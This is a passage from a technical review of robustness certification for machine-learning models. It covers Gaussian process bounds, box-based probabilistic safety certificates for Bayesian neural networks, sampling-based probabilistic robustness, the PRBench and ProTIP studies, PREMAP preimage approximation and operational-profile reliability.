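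The amount of training data is a separate limit. Exact training on N points takes time proportional to N³. The upper bound on the variance comes from an optimization problem with d + 2N + Nd variables, where d is the number of inputs that vary, and the computation grows with the cube of the number of variables. With 1,000 training images, going from 10 varying pixels to 196 raises the number of variables from about 12,000 to about 198,000, which multiplies the computation for each box by roughly 4,500. The largest model in these experiments used 7,500 training images, an eighth of MNIST's training set.

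Both certificates also depend on the prior, and more computation cannot remove this dependence. If the kernel is chosen for functions that vary slowly, the posterior will contain few functions with abrupt changes, and φ will be small even if the real relationship has a sharp jump that the training data missed. The prior also enters the 2018 bound directly, through K. The classification experiments used the single values of the kernel's parameters that best fitted the training data, so the certificates leave out uncertainty about those values. A φ of 0.001 therefore describes functions drawn from the model, and can be read as a real-world failure rate only if the prior describes the world well.

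Most deployed models are not Gaussian processes, and the group soon moved on to studying both questions for finite-width Bayesian neural networks. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 3*, which covers the FUN2MODEL project up to March 2024, describes its work on Bayesian robustness only for neural networks.

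## Robustness certificates for Bayesian neural networks

The posterior of a Bayesian neural network is a distribution over its weights, and the layers turn a simple distribution over weights into a complicated one over outputs. The formulas available for Gaussian processes do not apply, so the Oxford group developed methods that work directly on the weights, either by sampling networks or by enclosing ranges of weights in boxes.

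### The posterior over weights

Training starts from a prior p(w), usually a separate normal distribution for each weight. Bayes' rule then gives

p(w | data) ∝ p(data | w) · p(w).

The likelihood, p(data | w), is high for weights that give the training labels high probability. The right-hand side is easy to compute for any one set of weights, but turning it into a probability requires an integral over all possible weights. Nobody can compute that integral exactly for a realistic network, so software has to approximate the posterior.

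Variational inference (VI) picks the normal distribution that is closest to the posterior by some measure of divergence, usually treating the weights as independent. Such a distribution is easy to sample from, but it cannot represent a posterior with two separate peaks. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) makes no assumption about the posterior's shape. It builds a Markov chain of weight settings that, in the long run, visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. HMC produces a finite list of sample networks and is hard to apply to large networks. A third option, Monte Carlo dropout, multiplies the trained weights by random zeros and ones.

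### Two kinds of safety

Let T be a region of inputs, such as all images within a stated distance of a photograph, and let S be the set of acceptable outputs. Probabilistic safety is the posterior probability that a drawn network is safe on the whole region:

P_safe = Pr(f_w(x) is in S for every x in T), with w drawn from the posterior.

The claim is worst-case over inputs and probabilistic over weights. Some of the group's papers call this probabilistic robustness, although it involves no random input noise.

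A Bayesian network normally predicts the class with the highest probability after averaging over the posterior. Decision safety means that this class is correct for every input in T.

Either property can hold without the other. For example, a posterior might consist of three equally likely two-class networks, each of which gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 across T, except in a small region where the probability drops to 0.3. No network is safe on all of T, so P_safe is 0. But if the three regions don't overlap, the average probability of the correct class never falls below (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3)/3 = 0.7, and the decision is safe. Conversely, if 60% of the networks give the correct class a probability of 0.55 across T and the rest give it 0.1, P_safe is 0.6, but the average is 0.37, so the decision is wrong everywhere on T.

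P_safe is the relevant measure when a system draws one network and the attacker knows which one. In the example with three networks, this attacker always succeeds, while an attacker who must choose the input before the draw succeeds at most a third of the time.

### Drawing networks and checking each one

Drawing a Bayesian neural network's weights gives an ordinary network that an existing verifier can check. In *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019) used this to estimate the probability that a drawn network is robust. They repeatedly drew a network and checked it, then took the proportion that passed as their estimate.

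The sampling formula from statistical model checking gives the number of draws. Cardelli and colleagues accept an error of 0.075 at 92.5% confidence, which requires drawing 292 networks. Each draw requires a full verification run, so they wanted to stop earlier when possible. A sharper bound, due to Pascal Massart, needs fewer draws when the true probability is near 0 or 1, but that probability is unknown. In 2018, Jegourel and colleagues solved this problem for statistical model checking by using a confidence interval computed from the results so far. Cardelli and colleagues update this interval after every draw, recompute the number of draws required, and stop once they have reached it. They need at most 181 draws if the interval lies entirely above 0.9, and roughly 100 if every network passes.

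This method draws on probabilistic verification much more clearly than DLV or DeepGame do, although it still checks each network for the worst case. Its stopping rule comes from probabilistic verification, and Cardelli and colleagues present their robustness measures as cases of probabilistic reachability and safety, which researchers already used to analyse random processes.

However, the guarantee is coarse, because with an error of 0.075, an estimate of 1 is compatible with 7% of the networks being unsafe. The formula also assumes independent draws, but successive HMC samples are correlated, so the stated confidence is only approximate unless the samples are far enough apart in the chain.

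The method also depends on the check applied to each network. For handwritten ones and sevens, Cardelli and colleagues used the technique behind DeepGO and let only a small patch of pixels vary. For convolutional networks and all ten digits, they used gradient attacks instead. Because attacks can miss adversarial examples, the resulting estimates of robustness can be too high by more than the stated error.

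The three approximations gave clearly different results on the same tasks. On the ones and sevens, robustness changed gradually with VI and HMC as the region grew, but jumped from 1 to 0 with dropout, as it would for a network with fixed weights. On 50 digits under attack, dropout's estimates again clustered near 0 and 1, while HMC's were mostly in between. On a two-class set of German traffic signs, the HMC network was the most robust but in some cases less accurate than the others. Cardelli and colleagues suggest that dropout may underestimate the model's uncertainty.

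### Boxes of weights

*Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) replaced the statistical estimate with a certified lower bound. P_safe is the posterior mass of all weight settings that make the network safe on all of T. The full set of these settings is too complicated to find, but the mass of any part of it is a lower bound on P_safe. Wicker and colleagues draw weight settings, put a box around each one, and try to prove that every network in the box is safe. They then add up the mass of the boxes that pass, counting overlaps only once.

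Suppose a network has one weight w and outputs wx, where x ranges from 0.9 to 1.1. The posterior for w is normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, and an output is safe if it is above 0.5. When w is in the box from 0.8 to 1.2, the output is at least 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so every network in the box is safe. The box extends two standard deviations either side of the mean and holds about 0.954 of the posterior, so P_safe is at least 0.954. The true value is above 0.99999, because the output is safe for every x whenever w exceeds 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.556.

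A real network needs this calculation at every layer. Interval bound propagation computes a lower and an upper bound for each neuron. It multiplies the extremes of each weight by the extremes of the incoming value, keeps the smallest and largest of the four products, and sums the minimums and maximums separately across the inputs. The bounds are sound, but they become looser with each layer because the method ignores dependencies between neurons' values.

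Linear bound propagation keeps more of this information. In the example, w − 0.8 and x − 0.9 are both at least zero, so their product is too. Multiplying out gives

wx ≥ 0.8x + 0.9w − 0.72.

This line shows how the output depends on x and w, and the next layer can use that information. In the group's experiments on aircraft collision avoidance, linear bounds took about five times as long as interval bounds but raised the certified probability from 0.974 to 0.980 for one property and from 0.970 to 0.987 for another.

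### Why the mass disappears

The box from 0.8 to 1.2 works well for one weight, but with 100 independent weights, a box of the same relative width holds 0.954¹⁰⁰ of the mass, or less than 1%. Suppose the output is the average of 100 products, each with its own weight and input in the same ranges as before. This average is almost certain to be above 0.5, but the certificate depends heavily on the size of the box.

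| Range of each weight | Lowest output | Certified with 1 weight | Certified with 100 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.72 | 0.954 | 0.0095 |
| 0.7 to 1.3 | 0.63 | 0.997 | 0.763 |
| 0.6 to 1.4 | 0.54 | 0.9999 | 0.994 |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.45 | Nothing | Nothing |

The largest box contains unsafe networks, so it fails the check and adds nothing. Many small boxes don't solve the problem, because the number needed grows exponentially with the number of weights. A box that holds 95% of the mass has to extend about 3.5 standard deviations on either side of the mean for 100 weights, and about 5.4 for a million. In a deep network, a box that wide usually fails the check unless the standard deviations are tiny.

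Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks*, found posterior standard deviations of only about 0.00001 in the six MNIST networks from the group's 2020 paper. A box can then cover many standard deviations and still be small in absolute terms. But the networks in such a posterior are nearly identical, so certifying the posterior is close to certifying a single ordinary network.

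Batten and colleagues also found an error in the 2020 code for computing P_safe and corrected it before comparing methods. Their first method starts with a small box and enlarges it step by step until the check fails. In the table, that would mean stopping at the third row. Their second method also uses the network's gradient. If raising a weight increases the correct class's lead, or leaves it unchanged, the box grows faster in that direction. On one CIFAR-10 image, this raised the bound from 36.5% to 97.8%.

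The next table gives the average certified probability with each method limited to the same number of bound propagation runs. Batten and colleagues trained the 2 × 50 network to have a wider posterior, with standard deviations of about 0.001.

| Network | Largest pixel change | Accuracy | Fixed boxes | Growing boxes | Growing boxes with gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 × 128 neurons | 0.025 | 96% | 26.0% | 56.9% | 58.4% |
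| MNIST, 1 × 512 | 0.025 | 94% | 10.0% | 35.0% | 37.3% |
| MNIST, 2 × 256 | 0.001 | 92% | 72.0% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| MNIST, 2 × 512 | 0.001 | 82% | 22.0% | 22.0% | 26.1% |
| MNIST, 2 × 1,024 | 0.001 | 68% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MNIST, 2 × 50, wider posterior | 0.01 | 96% | 58.6% | 67.3% | 71.8% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0 | 72% | 22.0% | 27.1% | 35.6% |

Growing the boxes helps most on networks with one hidden layer and makes no difference on the largest network. The permitted pixel changes are also very small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one grey level, less than an ordinary image file can record. For CIFAR-10, the listed change is zero, so the figure covers only the original images.

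These results also cast doubt on the original MNIST figures. Wicker and colleagues reported a bound within 5% of a sampled estimate for the 2 × 512 network and concluded that their method could certify networks with millions of parameters. With the corrected code, the same approach certifies 22% on average for that network and nothing for the largest. Batten and colleagues also limited the computation, so the correction may not explain the whole drop, but little evidence remains for useful certificates at that scale.

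In *BNN-DP*, Adams, Patane and colleagues (2023) instead combined dynamic programming with bound propagation and convex relaxations to compute upper and lower bounds on a Bayesian neural network's predictions, according to Batten and colleagues. Patane and Laurenti, two of the paper's four authors, had worked on the Oxford certificates.

### Certifying the averaged decision

*Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Patane and colleagues, 2023) extended the Oxford group's earlier method with upper bounds on P_safe and bounds on the averaged prediction. An upper bound comes from boxes in which every network is unsafe. If such boxes hold 30% of the probability mass, P_safe is at most 0.7.

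The lower bound on the averaged prediction is the sum, over all boxes, of each box's mass times the lowest probability of the correct class inside it. Everything outside the boxes counts as zero. If the boxes hold 90% of the mass and the correct class always gets at least 0.8 inside them, the average is at least 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If they hold only 5%, the bound cannot exceed 0.05. Decision certificates therefore also weaken as the boxes lose mass in high dimensions.

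HMC represents the posterior as a finite list of networks, so Wicker and colleagues shrink each box to a single point. All the probability lies on these points, each with its own share. If 480 of 500 equally weighted networks pass, P_safe for that list is at least 0.96, with no sampling error. Under the 2019 method, those 500 networks would be a sample from a larger distribution, and the result would come with an error bound and a confidence level.

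The largest experiment covered an aircraft collision avoidance system made up of 40 small Bayesian neural networks, each with one hidden layer. Wicker and colleagues divided the whole input space into about 1.8 million regions and computed lower and upper bounds on P_safe for each. They called a region safe if P_safe was above 0.98 and unsafe if it was below 0.05.

| Correct advice | Certified safe | Certified unsafe | Undecided |
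|---|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | 77.9% | 21.1% | 0.9% |
| Strong left turn | 53.4% | 34.0% | 12.5% |
| Strong right turn | 55.0% | 37.0% | 7.9% |
| All five kinds of advice | 74.0% | 20.6% | 5.9% |

The system was 92% accurate, so for roughly 18% of inputs its advice was correct but not certified as robust. The strong turns did worst, possibly because the training data contained fewer examples of them. The whole calculation took 61 hours. This result is the group's most useful on Bayesian networks because it covers the whole input space and shows engineers where the system is weak. The calculation was possible because each network has only four inputs and about 5,000 parameters.

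Images were harder to certify. On a two-class set of traffic signs, an ordinary Bayesian network was 98% accurate, but Wicker and colleagues could not certify any of the images they tried. After training the network for robustness, they certified 53.8% of 250 images against changes of up to 2/255 per colour value, but accuracy fell to 72%. Guessing between two equally common classes would give 50%. They acknowledge that this accuracy is not good enough for deployment.

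They also certified that the network stays uncertain around 398 of 400 images of random noise and eight of ten nonsense traffic signs, none of which it should recognise. This property is useful in a system that hands difficult cases to a person, but it is easier to certify for a network that is rarely confident about anything.

### Training for certificates

The robust training came from an earlier paper by the same group, *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2021), which changed the likelihood in Bayes' rule. The ordinary likelihood is higher for weights that give the correct class a high probability at each training image. The modified likelihood also depends on the worst case within a small distance of that image. During training, the method draws sets of weights and uses interval bounds to find how far the correct class's probability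 could fall for each set.

Suppose a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 at an image, but the interval bounds guarantee only 0.4 nearby. The usual penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability, is 0.11 at the image and 0.92 in the worst case. Training on the worst case therefore pushes the posterior towards weights that raise the guaranteed probability. Wicker and colleagues report certifiably robust models on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and say the method can also bring a model's confidence closer to its accuracy.

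But modifying the likelihood changes the model, so the posterior no longer represents what the data imply under the original assumptions. The traffic-sign experiment also shows how much robust training can reduce accuracy.

*Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (2025) extends the idea to variational autoencoders, which turn an input into a random code and reconstruct the input from it. It likewise reduces training a random network to training deterministic ones. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) adds an adversarial penalty to Bayesian learning and derives guarantees for performance on new data, including data that an attacker has altered. These guarantees apply only to linear models, so they don't establish what robust training can guarantee on new data for Bayesian neural networks.

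### The dispute over inherent robustness

Some researchers have argued that Bayesian networks resist attack without special training. Carbone, Wicker and colleagues gave a theoretical reason in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (2020). Natural images fill only a thin part of the space of all possible pixel values. Training data determine how a network behaves on this part, but not how its output changes when an input leaves it.

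Suppose all the data lie on a horizontal line in a plane. Every network in the posterior fits the data on the line, but some give the correct class a higher score just above the line and others just below it. An attacker can use the gradient of any one network to find the direction in which its score falls. But when the attacker averages the gradients over the posterior, the upward and downward directions cancel, so the average doesn't show which way to move the input.

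The proof assumes unlimited data, infinitely wide networks and exact Bayesian inference. Even then, the conclusion concerns gradient attacks and does not rule out adversarial examples. A curve can be flat at one point and fall steeply nearby, and a search that doesn't rely on the local gradient could find the drop.

*Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the claimed robustness appears in practice. It used fairly simple attacks on three tasks: predicting labels from the posterior average, detecting adversarial examples through the model's uncertainty, and detecting inputs whose meaning differs from the training data. Networks trained with leading approximate methods were highly susceptible, as were those trained with HMC. The paper also identified conceptual and experimental errors in earlier work claiming inherent robustness.

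These failures refute the practical claim that a Bayesian network needs no further defence, but they do not refute the theorem, because no real network meets its assumptions. The HMC result is especially important because it makes the failures harder to blame on crude approximations such as VI, although HMC is also inexact in practice.

Batten and colleagues' measurements give limited support to their claim that Bayesian neural networks are naturally more resilient. Under a standard gradient attack with changes of up to 0.05, accuracy fell from 96% to 40% for the MNIST network with 128 neurons, and from 72% to 2% for the CIFAR-10 network. The two networks with wider posteriors remained more accurate, at 70% and 54%, but they also had fewer neurons per layer than most of the others, so the width of the posterior may not be the reason.

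Some evidence supports the weaker claim that HMC networks are more robust than VI networks. HMC did better on the traffic signs in 2019, and Wicker and colleagues certified higher average bounds for it on collision avoidance in 2023. These results do not show that either kind is robust enough to use.

### Certificates for an approximate posterior

Like the certificates for Gaussian process classifiers, the box method covers only the approximate posterior that the software uses. If the true posterior of the one-weight network had two equal peaks, around 1 and 0.4, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, VI might fit only the peak around 1. The box from 0.8 to 1.2 would still give a certificate of 0.954, but the true P_safe would be about 0.53, because almost every network in the other peak would be unsafe.

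The error is at most the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference between their probabilities for any event. In the example, this distance is about 0.5, and subtracting it from 0.954 gives a valid but weak bound. The Oxford certificates don't include such a correction, and for a large network the distance is usually unknown. HMC approaches the true posterior if it runs for long enough, but there is no simple way to tell whether a finite run has found every peak.

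The prior matters too, as it does for Gaussian processes. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) compares several priors on a breast cancer dataset with 569 cases, using measures of robustness and safety like those from 2019. The network with a normal prior had the smallest share of safe outcomes and the largest share of unsafe ones. One small dataset is not enough to determine which prior is best, but work on both certificates and attacks for Bayesian networks has mostly used normal priors, so the results may not carry over to other priors.

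For a deployed system, the approximate distribution may be the right thing to certify, since it produces the predictions. But the software usually averages a limited number of draws from that distribution, while a decision certificate for VI covers the exact average. If the certified margin is narrow, the decision could change when only a few draws are averaged. Fixing the list of networks in advance and certifying the average over that list, as the 2023 method does for HMC, avoids this problem.

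If the system uses only one network drawn from the posterior, an engineer can verify that network directly and reject it if it fails. A P_safe of 0.95 then mainly measures how strongly the model and the data favour safe networks at that input. It does not mean that the chosen network will be right 95% of the time.

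## Measuring how much of a neighbourhood is safe

Most deployed networks have fixed weights, so a probability about their robustness has to come from somewhere else, usually from random changes to the input. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, defines the probabilistic robustness of a network f at an input x as

PR(x, γ) = Pr(f(x′) = f(x)),

where x′ is a randomly altered copy of x within distance γ. The user has to say how x′ is drawn. Xingyu Zhao, Huang's former colleague at Liverpool, is now at the University of Warwick and still publishes with the Liverpool group.

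In an imaginary digit classifier, the correct class's lead is 10 minus the sum of the changes to all 784 pixels. Brightening every pixel by 0.0128, about three grey levels, changes the class, so no L∞ neighbourhood of that radius or larger is safe in the worst case. If each pixel instead changes independently by a random amount between −0.1 and 0.1, the changes mostly cancel, and their sum has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √(784/3) ≈ 1.6. The class changes only if the sum passes 10, which is more than six standard deviations from zero and happens about three times in ten billion draws.

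Suppose instead that the lighting varies, so that every pixel shifts by the same random amount between −0.1 and 0.1. Each pixel's change has the same distribution as before, and the images stay in the same neighbourhood. But the class now changes whenever the shift exceeds 0.0128, which happens with a probability of about 44%. The network is also unchanged, so the difference in probability comes entirely from the joint distribution of the pixel changes. This difference grows with the number of pixels, because independent changes cancel more thoroughly when there are more of them.

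The choice of radius can be just as misleading in high dimensions. Increasing the radius from 0.06 to 0.07 per pixel multiplies the volume of a 784-dimensional neighbourhood by about 10⁵², so a network could misclassify every image in the smaller neighbourhood and still have a probabilistic robustness of almost exactly 1 under uniform noise in the larger one.

### Sampling and rare failures

The simplest estimator draws noisy copies of the input, runs the network on each and counts how often the predicted class stays the same. Each draw either passes or fails, so the sampling formula from statistical model checking applies. If no draw fails, a tighter bound is available. With a failure probability of p, the chance that n independent draws all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting this to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n. A thousand draws without a failure therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate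 is below 0.3%. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million draws, and confirming the imaginary classifier's true failure rate would take about ten billion.

Zhao lists fifteen papers that estimate probabilistic robustness or a related measure. The first black-box estimator, from 2019, uses adaptive multi-level splitting, a close relative of subset simulation. It measures how close an image is to being misclassified by the correct class's lead over the other classes, which comes directly from the classifier's output. In each round, it keeps the noisy images with the smallest leads and uses a Markov chain to generate more like them.

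The gain in efficiency over plain sampling depends on the lead falling gradually towards the failures. Sampling may miss a small pocket of adversarial examples surrounded by images with large leads, and the estimate would then be too low.

*PROVEN* (2018) needs no sampling. It starts from the linear bounds that a worst-case verifier computes anyway and, as Zhao describes it, applies Hoeffding's inequality to the random noise. For the imaginary classifier with independent noise, this gives a failure probability of at most

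exp(−2 × 10² / (784 × 0.2²)) ≈ 0.0017.

The bound is millions of times higher than the true figure, but it is proved and adds almost no computation to the worst-case analysis. It would not hold for the lighting example, where the pixels change together.

Randomised smoothing, one of Huang's two preferred methods, also adds random noise. Zhao treats it separately because it certifies that no adversarial example exists within a certain radius, which is a worst-case claim.

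### Training against random noise

Adversarial training attacks each training image and teaches the network to classify the result correctly. Other methods train on randomly perturbed images instead. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods across 229 models, seven datasets and ten architectures. The table gives some of the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The noise is uniform, and the attack is AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks.

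| Training | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy under attack | Class kept, noise up to 0.03 | Class kept, noise up to 0.12 | Seconds per training pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.85% | 0% | 97.64% | 47.07% | 3 |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 0% | 99.12% | 70.48% | 3 |
| Worst noisy copies (CVaR) | 89.91% | 0% | 98.67% | 68.27% | 61 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 94.85% | 30 |
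| Hybrid (AT-PR) | 86.35% | 44.01% | 99.68% | 95.46% | 160 |

CVaR training concentrates on the noisy copies on which the network performs worst. The hybrid follows a proposal, also in Zhao's guide, to look for the widest cluster of adversarial examples near each image instead of the single most damaging example, since removing a wide cluster does more to raise the probability that a nearby input is safe.

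The standard network keeps the same prediction under nearly 98% of random changes, but fails on every image under attack. Its failures under noise are unevenly spread across images, since the prediction holds in at least 99% of draws for only about 90% of them. At a radius of 0.1, the network keeps its prediction 62% of the time under uniform noise and 44% of the time under Gaussian noise.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training provides probabilistic robustness "for free", and cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods. But their noise figures leave out images that the network misclassified before any noise was added. This is reasonable, because a network that keeps giving the same wrong answer is not robust in any useful sense, but it hides the accuracy that adversarial training loses on images without noise.

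Multiplying the noise figures by clean accuracy gives the share of all test images that the network classifies correctly both before and after the noise. At 0.03, this is 92.6% for the standard network and 83.5% for the adversarially trained one. At 0.12, the adversarially trained network does better, with 79.5% against 44.6%. A network trained on Gaussian noise reaches 92.8% at 0.03 and 79.6% at 0.12. If random noise is the only concern, training on noise therefore looks at least as good as adversarial training on this network, and it takes much less computation. Adversarial training is worth the extra computation when there is also an attacker.

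Zhang and colleagues report that training on noise also generalises better from training images to test images. This is plausible, but the gap they report for the PGD network at 0.03 is 11.4 percentage points, and adding that to the test score of 99.63% gives more than 100%. The gap probably also counts misclassified images.

### Misspelt prompts

A text-to-image model produces a different picture each time it runs, so there is no single class for a perturbation to change. *ProTIP* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, including Huang and Ruan, 2024) defines robustness as the probability that a random misspelling leaves the distribution of the model's pictures unchanged.

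ProTIP misspells a tenth of the words in a prompt by inserting, deleting, swapping or replacing letters, or by imitating keyboard slips. It uses CLIP, a network that represents texts and pictures as comparable vectors, to discard misspellings that change the meaning too much. It generates pictures from each remaining misspelt prompt and scores how well they match the original prompt. ProTIP counts the misspelling as a failure if a statistical test shows that these pictures score significantly lower than pictures generated from the original prompt.

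Generating pictures takes most of the computation, so the test examines the scores in up to five stages and can stop after any of them. In one experiment, Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image generator, passed on 347 of 400 misspellings of a prompt, and the test stopped after the first stage for 246 of those. An outer loop keeps drawing misspellings until a lower confidence bound on the pass rate reaches a target. As in the Oxford group's 2019 work on Bayesian networks, the number of draws depends on the results so far.

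Zhang and colleagues report that ProTIP verified a target of 0.8 for one prompt after 70 to 100 misspellings. Their printed formula does not support this. With confidence 1 − σ, the margin of error after n draws is

√((0.6 · ln(log₁.₁ n + 1) + ln(24/σ)/1.8) / n),

if the unmarked logarithms are natural ones, as is normal for such bounds. At n = 100 the margin is above 0.2 for every possible σ, so the lower bound stays below 0.8 even if no misspelling fails. At 95% confidence, it would take at least 146 misspellings, all harmless. Either the experiments used another formula or the confidence is lower than stated.

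The definition requires an identical distribution of pictures, but the inner test can't detect small differences without enough pictures. With more pictures, it would probably flag more misspellings. The resulting percentage therefore depends on both the model and the test, and the outer confidence bound doesn't cover the inner test's mistakes.

Comparisons are easier to trust when they use the same test. Zhang and colleagues placed three spelling and grammar correctors in front of the image generator and ranked them on 36 prompts. Autocorrect, a simple Python package, did best overall.

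### Polytopes inside the safe region

Kwiatkowska's group at Oxford used preimage approximation to prove that at least a certain proportion of a neighbourhood is safe. A standard verifier bounds the outputs for a given neighbourhood, whereas preimage approximation starts with the acceptable outputs and works backwards to the inputs that produce them, known as the preimage. In *PREMAP*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) approximate this set from the inside with polytopes, which are regions with flat faces. Every input inside the polytopes is provably safe, so their share of the neighbourhood is a lower bound on the safe share.

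For example, let two inputs x and y each range from −1 to 1, and let the correct class's lead be 1.5 − ReLU(x + y). At the corner (1, 1) the lead is −0.5, so a worst-case verifier answers "unsafe" and has nothing more to add. PREMAP uses the same kind of linear bound as those verifiers. Since x + y lies between −2 and 2, ReLU(x + y) is at most 0.5(x + y) + 1, and so

lead ≥ 0.5 − 0.5(x + y).

The right-hand side is at least zero wherever x + y ≤ 1. This proves the square safe except for a triangle in one corner, which has an area of 0.5 out of the square's 4, so at least 87.5% of the neighbourhood is safe.

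PREMAP then splits the problem by the sign of x + y. Where x + y is negative, the ReLU unit outputs 0 and the lead is 1.5. Elsewhere the lead is exactly 1.5 − x − y, which is at least zero when x + y is at most 1.5. The two polygons together cover 96.9% of the square, which is the true safe share. A real network has too many units to split them all, so PREMAP chooses to split the part of the neighbourhood where the polytope misses the most safe inputs. It also tunes the slopes of the linear bounds to make the polytopes larger, whereas a worst-case verifier tunes them to raise the lowest lead.

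On a set of aircraft collision avoidance networks, an exact method took 6,363 seconds on average and needed 131 polytopes. PREMAP covered 91% of the preimage in 11 seconds with 15 polytopes. The next table shows results for a digit classifier with six layers of 100 neurons when every pixel may change.

| Largest change per pixel | Polytopes | Share of the preimage covered | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
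| 0.06 | 2 | 100% | 3 s |
| 0.07 | 40 | 75.6% | 29 s |
| 0.08 | 290 | 75.1% | 218 s |
| 0.09 | 563 | 75.1% | 366 s |

The runs stopped once they had covered 75%, which is why three of the figures are so close. The figures are shares of the safe inputs, so the shares of the whole neighbourhood may be lower. Patches that can take any pixel values were harder to cover. One polytope was enough for a 3 by 3 patch in the centre of the digit, but 678 polytopes covered only 43% of the preimage for a 4 by 4 patch.

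### Where PREMAP relies on sampling

Computing the volume of a polytope exactly takes too long in high dimensions, so PREMAP samples random points from the neighbourhood and counts how many land inside the polytopes. It uses these counts to decide where to split, tune the bounds and decide when to stop. The sampling affects any claim about how large the polytopes are, but not the proof that each polytope contains only safe inputs.

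Zhang and colleagues describe their quantitative guarantees as exact rather than statistical. Their proof of soundness assumes the exact volume, but the algorithm calls a function that estimates it. The difference matters when a result is close to the threshold. They verified that controllers for two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft, choose the right action in at least 90% of a set of situations, and the certified share was 90.0% in both cases. If those volumes were estimates, the true ones could be just below the threshold. The controllers have so few inputs that software could compute the volumes exactly to check this.

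A comparison with α,β-CROWN shows the same gap on images. For one digit and changes of up to 0.04, α,β-CROWN had not reached a result after 267 seconds. PREMAP took three seconds to produce two polytopes that covered 100% of the neighbourhood, "up to sampling error". This is not a worst-case proof, because the coverage was estimated from random points, which would almost certainly miss a tiny uncovered corner.

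If the volume is estimated by sampling, running the network on the same random points gives a more direct estimate of the safe share and avoids the precision lost to linear bounds. Unlike this estimate, PREMAP provides the region itself, so an engineer can check whether a particular input lies in a certified polytope or see which inputs remain uncovered.

*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to convolutional networks. Its tool, PREMAP2, is at least ten times faster than the original PREMAP on control tasks and completes about three times as many of the non-trivial patch problems within the time limit. It also gives confidence intervals for the volumes and accepts non-uniform input distributions. The original PREMAP gave probabilities only for uniform noise, because it used volume alone, which counts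 every input as equally likely.

This line of work grew out of worst-case verification. PREMAP reuses the linear bounds and splitting from the α,β-CROWN family of tools, but with a different optimisation objective. FUN2MODEL helped fund the work, but nothing in the method comes from PRISM.

### Attackers and accidents

An attacker looks for changes that make the network fail, instead of sampling at random. The standard network in PRBench fails on only about 2% of small random changes, yet an attack defeats it on every image, so its 98% success rate on random changes is not evidence of security. Even an unskilled attacker can keep trying random changes. If each has a one in a million chance of causing a failure, a program that submits them will succeed after about a million attempts on average.

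Zhao accepts that worst-case analysis suits malicious settings, but argues that it is often unnecessary elsewhere. Sensor noise and typing errors are not deliberate, and safety engineers routinely accept a small risk if they can show that it is below a threshold. A worst-case verdict such as DLV's also does not measure how many of the inputs fail. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) adds that requiring robustness to most perturbations instead of all of them eases the trade-off with accuracy. That trade-off can be large, as in PRBench, where PGD training lowered clean accuracy by 11 points.

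Defenders also point out that worst-case methods struggle with large models. This is true of proofs, and ProTIP could hardly have used one on Stable Diffusion. That difficulty is a reason to measure an easier property, but it does not show that the easier property is enough, because a network that is too large to verify may still have attackers.

The argument from natural faults is stronger if the noise in the calculation resembles those faults, but often it doesn't. Twelve of the fifteen papers in Zhao's list use noise bounded by a norm, two use changes such as rotation, and one uses misspelt text. Glare, fog and a dirty lens change neighbouring pixels together, as in the lighting example, where the failure probability rose from three in ten billion to 44%. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025), judging by its full title, seeks a conservative estimate when the distribution is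 unknown. The more conservative the estimate, the closer it comes to the worst case, because an unrestricted distribution can put all its weight on a single adversarial example.

For a camera in a known setting, engineers can record real disturbances and sample from those. The result would still describe the neighbourhood of one image at a time, and the failure rate of the whole system also depends on which images the camera will capture.

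## Reliability assessment from operational profiles

Before a robot goes into service, a regulator wants to know how likely it is to fail on the next input it meets. The answer depends on the operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs that will come up in use. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, define a classifier's probability of misclassification per input (pmi) as

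pmi = ∫ I(x) · Op(x) dx.

Here I(x) is 1 if the network misclassifies the input x and 0 if it doesn't, and Op(x) is the profile's density at x. If inputs arrive independently from a fixed profile, pmi is the share of inputs that the network misclassifies in the long run. Safety engineers have long used a similar measure, the probability of failure on demand, for conventional software, such as that in nuclear protection systems.

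Test accuracy matches accuracy in service only if each kind of input is as common in the test set as in service. Suppose a network misreads 1% of road signs by day and 20% at night. Its error rate is 10.5% on a test set with equal numbers of both, but 1.95% for a vehicle that encounters 5% of its signs at night. Developers often balance their data this way because they want the network to do well on every kind of input. Even with a representative test set, they would need about 300,000 labelled images, all classified correctly, to show with 95% confidence that pmi is below 0.00001.

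Local robustness does not measure how often an input occurs or whether the network's answer is correct. Zhao and colleagues therefore measure how often the network correctly classifies random inputs near a given one, a property known as astuteness.

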